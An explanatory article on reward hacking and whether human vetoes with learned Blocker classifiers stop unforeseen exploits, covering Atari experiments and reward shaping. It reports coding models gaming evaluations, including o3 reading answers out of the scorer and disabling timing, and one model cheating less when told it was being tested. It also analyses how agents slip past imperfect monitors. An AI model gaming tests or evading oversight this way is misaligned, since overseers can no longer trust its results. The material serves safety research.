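# Human Vetoes and Reward Hacking That Nobody Foresaw

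## Reward hacking and the proposal to block it

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high reward but that the reward's designer did not want. It occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers have documented it in video games, simulated robots and, more recently, language models that write software. One proposed remedy is to have a person review the program's actions and block any that look wrong before they take effect. The person might catch a trick that the designer never imagined. Whether this works depends on several assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another.

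### Agents, rewards and returns

A cleaning robot, the running example that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The robot is the agent, the system that learns. The office, with its furniture and its dirt, is the environment. At each step the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or scrubbing, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. After each action it receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the total reward over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

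G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training shifts the policy towards whatever brings a higher return. The designer's wishes enter the calculation only through the reward.

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step at which it sees no mess, and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 20 steps, and cleaning the office properly takes the first 12. If later rewards count in full, a robot that cleans properly gets a return of 8, while one that closes its eyes at the start gets 20. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about 1.6 and 8.8, a proportionally larger gap, because the rewards for cleaning come late.

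The robot closing its eyes is a reward hack, and an exploit is a particular way of hacking a reward. Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as what happens when an objective has an easy solution that formally satisfies it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Theorists have since defined it mathematically, but the informal definition is enough for now.

Careful designers can also produce such failures. A robot's sensors show only part of the office, so the reward has to rest on partial evidence. A measure can correlate with success until something optimises it hard. A designer who notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach, and rewards bleach use, may get a robot that pours bleach down the drain. The flaw may even lie outside the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates exploits of a badly chosen reward from exploits of a leaky environment.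 In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging enemy units let the enemies' shields recover so that they could damage them again. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the reward was reasonable, but the seekers used a quirk in the physics to ride on top of boxes and reach the hiders' shelter.

### From a boat race to coding models

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the standard illustration of reward hacking. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught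 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for reward hacking by current language models, though it could explain the behaviour of the boat-racing agent, which had no idea what a race is. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a case in which evaluators asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Their scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer that it had already computed. o3's program looked up that answer inside the running scorer and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that the timing depended on, so the work seemed to take almost no time. The evaluators then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered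 "no" every time.

Instructions not to hack helped little. On another task, o3 planned a hack in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt and in 70 per cent with the added line "Please do not reward hack", according to a table reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). The problem was severe on these tasks. Across a broader set of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in only 0.7 per cent of o3's runs, though it may have missed some.

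A year later, METR (2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same setup. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. The cheating also undermined METR's estimate of the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

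Reward hacking is widespread, but its rate varies greatly between models. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every coding model tested searched for the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems, even though the environment no longer contained the answer. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that rates in the same tests ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, but clearer evidence that their hacks grow more elaborate, up to an attack on the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026.

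In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in one test environment. The rate was 34 per cent, and it fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, but it is a reason to doubt that a low rate of reward hacking in a test always carries over to ordinary use.

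### A person with a veto

After the boat race, the two OpenAI researchers suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept their agent from going in circles. They mentioned that a human could share control with the agent, and a human veto is a strict version of shared control.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's chosen action takes effect at once. Under the proposal, the action goes first to an overseer, a person who sees the current situation and the action the agent has chosen. The overseer lets acceptable actions through and blocks the rest, usually substituting a safe action. The agent may also receive a penalty, a negative reward for having tried. A blocked action never reaches the environment, so it does no damage and earns no reward there.

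The original worry was more about accidents than reward hacking. An agent that learns purely by trial and error has to cause a disaster before it can learn to avoid one, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a public road. Developers of self-driving cars therefore put a safety driver behind the wheel. A person would also stop a reward hack on seeing it, so the same arrangement might prevent both.

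Nobody can keep watch like this throughout training, since an agent may need 100 million frames to learn one simple Atari game, so the proposal has a second stage. Each of the overseer's decisions provides a labelled example: a situation, an action and a verdict. Once there are enough examples, the developers train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's verdicts, and it takes over for the rest of training. The scheme had mixed results when tested on three Atari games.

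This is promising against unforeseen exploits because an overseer can stop an exploit without having predicted it. An overseer only has to watch the boat to stop it on its third lap of the lagoon, whereas a designer writing a rule against circling there would have to think of the lagoon beforehand.

### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

Unforeseen exploits are all ones the designer did not think of, but they differ in when a person would recognise them. How well the veto works depends heavily on that timing.

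Some reward hacks are obvious as soon as the agent proposes them. On a programming-contest problem, o3 wrote code that replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always reported success. METR had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating but had not blocked this method. Even so, someone reading the code before it ran could have objected to it. This hack was easy to recognise because o3 explicitly described its strategy. The evaluators noted that recognising a hack in harder cases requires knowing the task well and reading the code carefully.

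Other exploits look innocent when the agent acts, and a person can recognise them only from their consequences. Dharna and colleagues recount an example from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Researchers trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and to their surprise it succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts. In the recorded games, they found that the agent had stayed on the first level, where it hunted, killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster's appearance change repeatedly at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. An overseer who saw only the proposal to eat a mold would probably have approved it.

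The StarCraft researchers had a similar surprise in another experiment, where rising rewards led them to think that their agents were learning to fight. The agents had instead learned to leave the area in which the simulator let them control their units, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought well. Any single step towards the edge could have been an ordinary manoeuvre. The CoastRunners exploit is a milder case. An observer couldn't recognise it from one turn of the boat but could after a few laps, which would do little harm.

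People also fail to recognise some exploits even afterwards. In an experiment on learning from human judgements, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip that came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the judges approved of what they saw. Outside reinforcement learning, an image program called CycleGAN had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. It hid the detail missing from the maps in a faint, high-frequency pattern. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, although the same patch of the map looked plain grey.

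Both cases came to light because somebody eventually looked in a different way. An exploit that nobody ever recognised would not appear in any collection of examples, so the published record must understate how common this kind is. METR's check of its own methods gives a small sign of the gap. It searched one set of runs for suspiciously high scores and separately had a language model review the same runs. Both methods found the same two hacks, the model alone found two more, and the search alone found one.

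Whether a reviewer recognizes an exploit depends on their expertise and time as well as on the exploit itself. Sakana AI, a research company, built an agent to speed up programs for graphics chips. One of the resulting programs did no computation and left in place an answer that the reference program had stored in memory. According to a 2025 forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, the company did not detect this, and independent researchers found it after the release. peralice nearly made a similar mistake with Claude Fable 5.2. On a quick skim, the runs marked as cheating looked like errors by the automatic grader, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

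### The argument for the veto

The case for expecting a veto to stop unforeseen exploits rests on five premises:

1. A person can recognise an exploit that nobody foresaw.
2. The person can do so while it is still possible to avert it.
3. The person, or a reliable substitute, can watch enough of the agent's actions.
4. Blocking one exploit also covers its variants.
5. The agent does not learn to work around the veto.

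The overseer must be able to recognize an exploit and must also be watching in time to block it. The NetHack researchers understood the mold trick once they looked, but by then the agent had collected its reward many times. How much watching is "enough" depends on the stakes. If a single success would do irreparable harm, someone or something has to check every action, but occasional checks can be enough for an exploit that matters only through endless repetition. The premise about variants is needed because an exploit is rarely one exact sequence of moves. The boat, for example, could have circled the other way or found different targets. The agent also keeps learning while the overseer blocks it. Vetoes change which actions bring reward, so the agent's policy will change too, and the hope is that it will drop the exploit.

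If all five premises hold, an agent exploring more or less at random may find an exploit that its designer never considered, but the overseer or the Blocker sees the proposed action, recognises it and stops it in time. The exploit earns no reward, so training does not reinforce it. The veto also covers similar actions, and the agent finds no way around it. The agent then gets its highest available return from behaviour that the overseer would allow, and the designer does not have to fix the reward function.

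The conclusion is only that the agent would gain nothing from unforeseen exploits, and it applies only to exploits for which all five premises are true. The agent might still play badly, and an overseer who blocked too many actions could leave it with few worthwhile ones.

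## Human intervention in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and two colleagues, working at Oxford and Stanford, put the proposal into practice in *Trial without Error* (2017). They trained agents to play Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner while a person, and later a classifier, blocked forbidden actions. They called the scheme Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) and wanted an agent to learn a task without a single disastrous mistake. Their Pong and Space Invaders setups have little to do with reward hacking. In Road Runner, though, an agent can collect more points by dying than by playing on, and the researchers hoped that blocking actions would stop it from doing so.

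### The scheme, step by step

At each moment the overseer sees the state of the game, s, and the agent's proposed action, a. An acceptable action earns the game's ordinary reward, R(s, a). If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe action, a*, and the agent receives a penalty, r*, instead of the reward for a*.

*Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the four researchers, gives an example from Pong, a table-tennis game. The agent moves a paddle up and down, and the person wants to keep it away from the bottom of the screen. The agent first proposes "down" while the paddle is still high enough, and the person allows it. One step later the agent proposes "down" again, but the paddle is now too near the edge, so the person sends "up" instead. To the agent, pressing "down" at that spot moved the paddle up and brought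 a penalty. Blocking therefore changes how the game responds to an action as well as the reward for it. The researchers considered whether this would make the games harder to learn, but saw no sign that it did.

They defined a catastrophe as an action that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Hitting a pedestrian is a catastrophe, for example, whereas driving too slowly is just bad driving. They deliberately left the rest of the definition open so that the overseer's decisions would determine what else counted.

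Each stored decision carries a label y, which is 1 if the person blocked the action and 0 otherwise. The Blocker that learns from these labels is a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used to classify images. It takes in the screen and the proposed action and produces a number p between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the action resembles those that the person blocked. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

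−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

a standard measure of error that grows when p is far from the label.

This measure penalises a missed catastrophe and a false alarm equally, but a miss is far worse, because it lets the catastrophe happen, while a false alarm loses the agent one useful move. The researchers therefore chose a threshold and blocked every action whose p exceeded it. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the Blocker would stop an action with a p of 0.2, even though the person would probably have let it pass. The researchers suggested starting with a very low threshold, which stops nearly everything doubtful, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

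The person keeps watching until the Blocker does well on labelled examples held back from its training. The Blocker stays on permanently after the handover, because an agent that has learned to avoid a forbidden action may later forget this and try it again. HIRL works with any learning algorithm because it changes only the signals between agent and game. A Blocker trained alongside one agent can also supervise another.

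### What the researchers forbade

An Atari agent's deaths do no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophic. They also had to decide what would replace an action that the Blocker stopped. Learning to imitate the person's choice of substitute would have made the Blocker's task harder, so they used simpler rules.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | What happened after a block |
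|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The agent made the same move without firing |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | The agent took a penalty and chose again |

The rule for Road Runner had a gap. To ensure the agent always had a move, the Blocker never stopped the action with the lowest score, however high that score was.

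All the forbidden outcomes were locally avoidable, meaning the agent could still prevent them by changing its action at the last moment. The overseer had to recognize when such an outcome was about to happen but did not need any skill at the games.

Saunders and Sastry did the overseeing themselves. They slowed each game down and watched a fresh agent for 4.5 hours, then paused the game to train the Blocker. The game then ran at full speed under the Blocker for another 12 to 24 hours. They oversaw only a small part of the agents' play. In Pong, they oversaw about 20,000 frames, including 120 attempts at the forbidden move. *Trial without Error*, a short conference version by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), reports about 40,000 overseen frames for Space Invaders, where the agent trained for some 5 million.

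Space Invaders also caused an unexpected sampling problem. The player moves along the bottom of the screen beneath three barriers, and the agent starts on the left. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalised. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, and the overseer would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect examples of the agent shooting at them. The researchers avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre and some on the right.

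This fix was easy because everyone could see that there were two more barriers. The same problem can arise elsewhere because a person's vetoes change where the agent goes, and therefore which examples the Blocker learns from. If the missing examples had involved an exploit that nobody had thought of, the researchers would not have known where to place the agent.

Banning a whole class of actions can also rule out good play. In Space Invaders, the overseer's rule would forbid shooting a narrow slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it, which may be a sensible tactic. The researchers noted this possibility, but their agent did not seem to use the tactic, and blocking did not harm its score.

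### Zero catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. Under HIRL, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. A comparison agent that was penalized but not blocked kept causing catastrophes in every game.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had never supervised. Saunders and colleagues tried it on agents with different network designs, on one that used a different learning algorithm, and on a "catastrophe loving" agent, which had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone in a modified version of the game. The Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone without preventing the agents from mastering Pong.

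Evans shows how the Pong Blocker behaved in situations missing from its training data. The overseer always stepped in before the paddle came within 20 units of the forbidden zone, so the training examples contained no frames closer than that. At shorter distances, the Blocker still stopped every "down" move, but it also needlessly stopped most "up" moves, which took the paddle away from the zone. This somewhat overcautious blocking slightly lowered the agent's final score in this version of the experiment.

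These are good results for a very simple task. Whether a move in Pong is forbidden depends only on the paddle's height, and a network that has learned the boundary in one place can apply it elsewhere. Even the catastrophe-loving agent could enter the zone only by moving down, so it had no unusual route to try. An agent trained on the normal score might drift into the zone, but it would have no reason to keep looking for a way past the Blocker, because entering the zone earns no points.

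### Why dying pays in Road Runner

Road Runner gives the agent such a reason. The player controls a bird chased along a road by a coyote, and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. The player usually loses a life by touching the coyote, which is easy to avoid on Level 1 by running away.

An agent that dies at the right moment on Level 1 has to repeat part of the level. It already plays that stretch well, so it collects the points there again. If it survives, it moves on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master and at first brings in little. Dying pays whenever

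expected points from repeating Level 1 > expected points from going on to Level 2,

where both sides depend on how well the agent currently plays. An agent that keeps dying on Level 1 gets hardly any practice on Level 2, so the right-hand side stays small. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a strategy that small changes do not improve, and remark that a human player would never get stuck in it.

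They also point out that the game does reward players for staying alive, but that their agents never became good enough to learn this. The scoring therefore leads only weak players into the trap, since a player who had mastered Level 2 would do better to go on.

Researchers knew about this exploit before the experiment. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) sorted Atari games by how hard they are to explore. It put eight of them, including Road Runner, in a group where simple random exploration finds a "score exploit", which maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. Its Road Runner agents averaged between about 25,000 and 51,000 points after 200 million frames, depending on the algorithm and settings. Judged by score alone, these agents would look like experts, since the human player in *Deep Q-learning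 from Demonstrations* (2017) scored 20,200 at best. That paper also observes that agents typically beat humans at Road Runner by using an exploit quite unlike human play.

Banning deaths on Level 1 should eliminate the exploit, because the exploit requires the agent to die there. The overseer only has to notice that the coyote is about to catch the bird, and doesn't have to work out why the agent is about to die or whether dying would increase its reward.

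### The exploit comes back

The first full attempt looked successful for a long time. Early in training, the agent rarely died. The death rate spiked a few times, but the score fell each time, so these were ordinary failures of the Blocker that didn't benefit the agent. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed and stayed almost as high as that of an agent with no oversight.

When the researchers watched the recordings, they found that the Blocker was still stopping the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another. The agent ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The top of the screen looks different from the rest of the road, and the researchers presumed that this was why the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. An even earlier version of the Blocker had failed in the same way, with the agent finding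 different ways to die.

A person would easily have seen that a bird standing in a corner while a coyote approaches is about to die, whatever the background looks like. But the overseer had stopped watching long before the agent learned the new exploit. If the overseer saw about 20,000 frames, the agent learned it after roughly 800 times as many. The overseer had watched a beginner that mostly ran into the coyote by accident, and the Blocker then had to generalize from those examples to an agent that gained reward from some deaths.

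The design of the scheme made the failure worse. The scheme penalizes the agent only when the Blocker blocks an action, so when the Blocker misses a death, the agent keeps its extra points and training reinforces whatever it did to earn them. Saunders and colleagues compared the process to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent doesn't need to understand the Blocker to find these errors, because it tries many things and the Blocker stops most, but not all, of the profitable deaths.

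A little arithmetic shows how hard it is for a Blocker to be good enough. Suppose that it has one blind spot, which the agent wanders into with probability q on any given frame. The chance that the agent finds it at least once in n frames is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is one in a million and n is 16 million, the agent should reach the blind spot about 16 times, and the chance that it never does is about one in nine million. This calculation is only illustrative, since real exploration is less regular. Still, a Blocker can be right almost all the time and leave a gap that the agent will find during a long training run. The agent learns to return to the gap if it contains an exploit, whereas an accident gives it no reason to return.

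### Twenty minutes of corrections

The researchers responded by checking the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and correcting those the overseer had labelled wrongly. The corrections took them 20 minutes, and the retrained Blocker did much better.

| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame | Roughly one death every |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
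| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The corrections cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, and the final Blocker's rate was a fiftieth of the rate with no oversight. That is a large improvement for 20 minutes' work, but the goal was no deaths at all, and at the final rate 10 million frames would still include about a thousand.

The repair complicates the researchers' explanation of the failure. They attributed it to novelty, because the original examples did not include a death in the top corner. Yet they describe correcting old labels and don't mention adding new examples. If that correction helped so much, label errors must have caused much of the failure. Novelty and label errors probably both mattered. When a person hesitates for a frame or two before blocking, the Blocker is trained to classify some dangerous moments as safe, and a network trained on such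 errors is likely to do worst in situations unlike its training examples. Saunders and colleagues did not say which deaths remained after the correction, so it is unclear whether the agent was still earning points from any of them.

A follow-up experiment gives another reason to distrust a Blocker that passes its tests. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) used two small grid worlds where an agent moves from square to square towards a goal and must avoid fire or water. Their agent first learned a model of how the world responds to its actions and planned with it, which gave the overseer better examples to label. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, the resulting Blocker caught every catastrophic action in a held-out set from the water world. But the agent still ended up in the water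 22 times during training in that world, compared with 100 times without a Blocker.

The same work also trained a Blocker on examples from an agent that did not plan. It caught 96 per cent of the catastrophic actions in the held-out set, but reduced the number of catastrophes in the water world only from 188 to 157. HIRL ends human oversight on the basis of held-out results like these, and both Blockers performed worse in use than those results suggested.

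### An exploit the overseer already knew about

The researchers thought that HIRL could fix or reduce a reward hack that somebody had already observed, provided that a person could block it. They warned that if the Blocker is imperfect, an agent that explores at random will eventually try something that gets past it. After one hack is blocked, the agent is therefore likely to find another, perhaps subtler one, a pattern called "nearest unblocked strategy".

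The Road Runner results show only that human vetoes, passed on through a classifier, could make a known exploit much rarer without eliminating it. The researchers knew about the exploit before they started and chose a forbidden outcome, dying on Level 1, that covered every variation of it. Dying in the top corner was an unexpected route to the exploit, but the existing rule already covered it.

The experiment did not test whether an overseer can recognise an exploit that they have never heard of. HIRL allows an overseer to block anything they find unacceptable, but Saunders and Sastry started with a list of one outcome to block per game. They never had to decide whether a piece of odd but successful play was cheating or merely clever. Nor did they have to make that decision early enough to intervene, because they had picked outcomes that a person could avert at the last moment.

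Knowing the exploit also helped the researchers notice when the Blocker failed. They learned that the early Blocker had failed from a rise in the death rate, which is easy to measure. If nobody had identified the exploit, they would not have known what to count. The score would have risen, the Blocker would have flagged few problems, and the run would have looked like a success. The researchers might still have noticed the exploit in recordings, but they would have had less reason to watch them.

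A fairer test for unforeseen exploits would use an overseer who had not read about the game and whose only instruction was to stop play that went against its purpose. Such a test could use the seven other Atari games with a score exploit on the 2016 list, which include Seaquest and Kung-Fu Master. The 2018 conference version of the HIRL work, however, contains no reward hack, because it reports the zero catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders but leaves out Road Runner.

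### Keeping the person on call

The top-corner exploit succeeded when nobody was watching, so it may help to bring the person back from time to time. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the paper's first author said that in many domains it might not be possible to hand all oversight to the Blocker. If the agent reaches some situations only late in training, either the person has to watch throughout or something has to detect the new situations and call the person back. He would have preferred an AI that could detect when a situation was unfamiliar and request feedback only then.

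*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), which cites HIRL as earlier work, also considers unfamiliar situations. Its notion of novelty is meant to cover situations for which the agent has no learned model, rather than ones where it only expects to do worse than a human expert. A detector for this kind of novelty could plausibly have raised an alarm in Road Runner, because the top of the screen looked so different. It would be less useful against an exploit made up of ordinary moves in ordinary places.

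In robotics, researchers have recently automated more of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene* (2026) adds a learned module that detects when a robot's attempt at a task is going wrong and steers it back to a state from which it can make progress. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), the module keeps learning alongside the robot's policy, whereas the Blocker in HIRL stayed fixed once the person stopped overseeing the agent. A human can still take over in both systems.

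Both systems deal mainly with robots that are stuck or unsafe, and their methods may not carry over to reward hacking. *UniIntervene* decides when to step in partly by estimating the value of the robot's current course. If the task's reward had a loophole, a robot exploiting it would probably appear to be doing well, so the module would be unlikely to interrupt. The overseers in the Atari experiments judged actions without considering the score, so they could object to a death that earned points.

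## Blocking compared with reward shaping

When an agent in the Atari experiments proposed a forbidden action, the overseer stopped the action and the agent also paid a penalty. A penalty alone would be much simpler, because nobody would have to stand between the agent and the game. It is one form of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards or penalties to the original reward to guide learning. If R is the original reward and F is the addition, the agent learns from

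R′ = R + F.

Designers mostly use shaping to speed up learning. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before reaching it by chance, and small bonuses along the way let it start learning sooner. Whether shaping can also stop reward hacking depends on the form of F.

### How a bonus can backfire

A carelessly designed shaping bonus can create a new exploit. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

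Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a road that has four positions and a goal at the end. A rider loses 1 point for each move along the road and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the rider gains a point by going forward and back. Without discounting, it can repeat this until it has earned more than any reward for reaching the goal.

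In a similar example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball might touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that each added component gives the agent one more thing to exploit.

### Why some bonuses cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for positions nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

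F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns points by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays them back when it returns. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still make a step forward worth 2 points, but a step back now costs 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, its discounted bonuses add up to

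[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the next one takes it away again. Every later potential except the last disappears in the same way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends on its start and end but not on the route. The agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state. In a task that goes on forever, the term for the final state shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the standard precaution of setting the potential of every final state to zero.

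Under these conditions, the bonuses change the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). An optimal policy, meaning one with the highest expected return, therefore remains optimal after the shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the optimal policy in some environment, so a designer would need to know more about the environment to rule out such a change.

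### An exploit that is already optimal

Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is a reward hack. If circling the lagoon earns the CoastRunners boat the highest possible return, circling will still earn the highest return after the designer adds a potential-based bonus for progress around the course.

In Road Runner, such a bonus would fail as a punishment. Suppose the designer gives death a potential of −1,000 and every other state a potential of 0. The agent loses 1,000γ points when the bird dies. One step later the bird is back on the road, and the agent receives 1,000 points, which are worth 1,000γ after one step of discounting. The loss and the gain cancel, so the agent keeps its extra points from repeating the level.

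Potential-based shaping could still help in Road Runner, because dying on Level 1 is only a local optimum. It attracts an agent only if the agent plays Level 2 badly, so a bonus that helped the agent learn Level 2 might lead it to stop dying on Level 1. The designer would have to choose the potentials carefully. Klassen points out that learning becomes easy when each state's potential equals the best return obtainable from that state. But if the score contains an exploit, these potentials will include the exploit's points and guide the agent towards it.

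The theorem also guarantees only that policies keep the same ranking, so an agent in training may still learn a low-ranking one. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a bonus that encourages a language model to vary its reasoning. Although the shaping preserved the optimal policy, its designers worried that the model would maximize the bonus and neglect the task, so they capped the bonus and gave it only for correct answers.

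A penalty against hacking must therefore change the optimal policy. A fixed penalty for every death on Level 1, with no later reward to cancel it, would do this. But to know what to penalise, someone must either describe the exploit in advance or recognise it when it happens. This is still true when the search for exploits is automated. *IR³* (2026) proposes subtracting a "hacking" component from a language model's reward, but the features that make up that component must be identified first.

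### Removing actions instead of changing rewards

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) puts reward shaping and blocking into one framework, which HIRL later built on. In this framework, a program passes messages between the agent and the environment. A person can use the program to change the rewards the agent receives (reward shaping) or to stop certain actions from reaching the environment (action pruning). The overseer's veto is a form of action pruning.

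One example is a grid with a goal worth 1 point and pits of lava worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the person overseeing it sends no action to the environment. The agent receives a reward of −200 or lower and stays on the same square. It cannot tell whether the person or the environment caused this.

Abel and colleagues also proved a limit on how bad the agent's mistakes can be. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. They assume a person can estimate this value to within β for every state and action. The person then allows an action only if its estimate is within 2β of the highest estimate for that state.

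The best action always passes this test. The person may underestimate it by up to β and overestimate a rival by up to β, so it can look at most 2β worse than the rival. A bad action can pass too. Suppose that β is 1 and the best action is worth 10, but the person estimates it at 9, which is still the highest estimate. Another action with an estimate of 7 just passes, and its true value may be as low as 6. The agent can therefore choose an action up to 4β worse than the best one.

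The paper's inequality applies this limit to the agent's whole policy, but the proof covers only single actions. An agent that loses 4β at every step could lose as much as 4β/(1 − γ) in total, which is 400β when the discount factor γ is 0.99, as in the Atari experiments.

Reward hacking raises a more serious problem, because Q\* is the return under the reward as written. The rule is guaranteed never to block the action with the highest Q\*, even if that action is an exploit. In that case, a person who knew these values perfectly (β = 0) would allow the exploit and block honest work.

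To stop exploits, the person would have to estimate how much each action contributes to the intended task. The 4β limit would then be useful, but it would hold only if the estimates were accurate for every action, including those whose effects nobody has thought about. An overseer in NetHack who saw no harm in eating a yellow mold would make a large error on the very action the exploit relies on. The agent would also still maximise the flawed reward, so it might seek out the worst action the rule allowed.

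### When hacking still pays

To compare the effects of penalties and vetoes, suppose that an exploit earns a reward of H and honest work earns a smaller reward, V. An overseer or an automatic detector notices an attempted exploit with probability q.

Under a penalty alone, the exploit goes ahead whether or not anyone notices, but an agent that is caught receives −P instead of H. Its average payoff from hacking is

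(1 − q)H − qP.

This is higher than V, and hacking pays, whenever

q < (H − V)/(H + P).

With H = 10, V = 4 and P = 10, the threshold is 6/20, or 0.3. A detector that caught only a third of all attempts would make hacking a losing strategy.

Now suppose that the overseer has a veto, substitutes honest work for a blocked exploit and adds no penalty. A blocked attempt pays V and an unnoticed one pays H, so the average payoff is

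(1 − q)H + qV.

The agent loses nothing when an attempt at the hack is blocked, so its expected return from trying is higher than V, its return from not trying, whenever q, the probability that the overseer catches an attempt, is below 1. Even an overseer who catches 99 attempts in 100 leaves the agent with a reason to continue.

| Chance of detection | Average payoff from hacking, penalty only | Average payoff from hacking, veto only | Exploits that get through per 100 attempts, veto only |
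|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 8.8 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8.2 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7 | 50 |
| 0.9 | −8 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 | −10 | 4 | 0 |

Honest work always pays 4. Under a penalty alone, all 100 attempts would take effect, however many the detector noticed.

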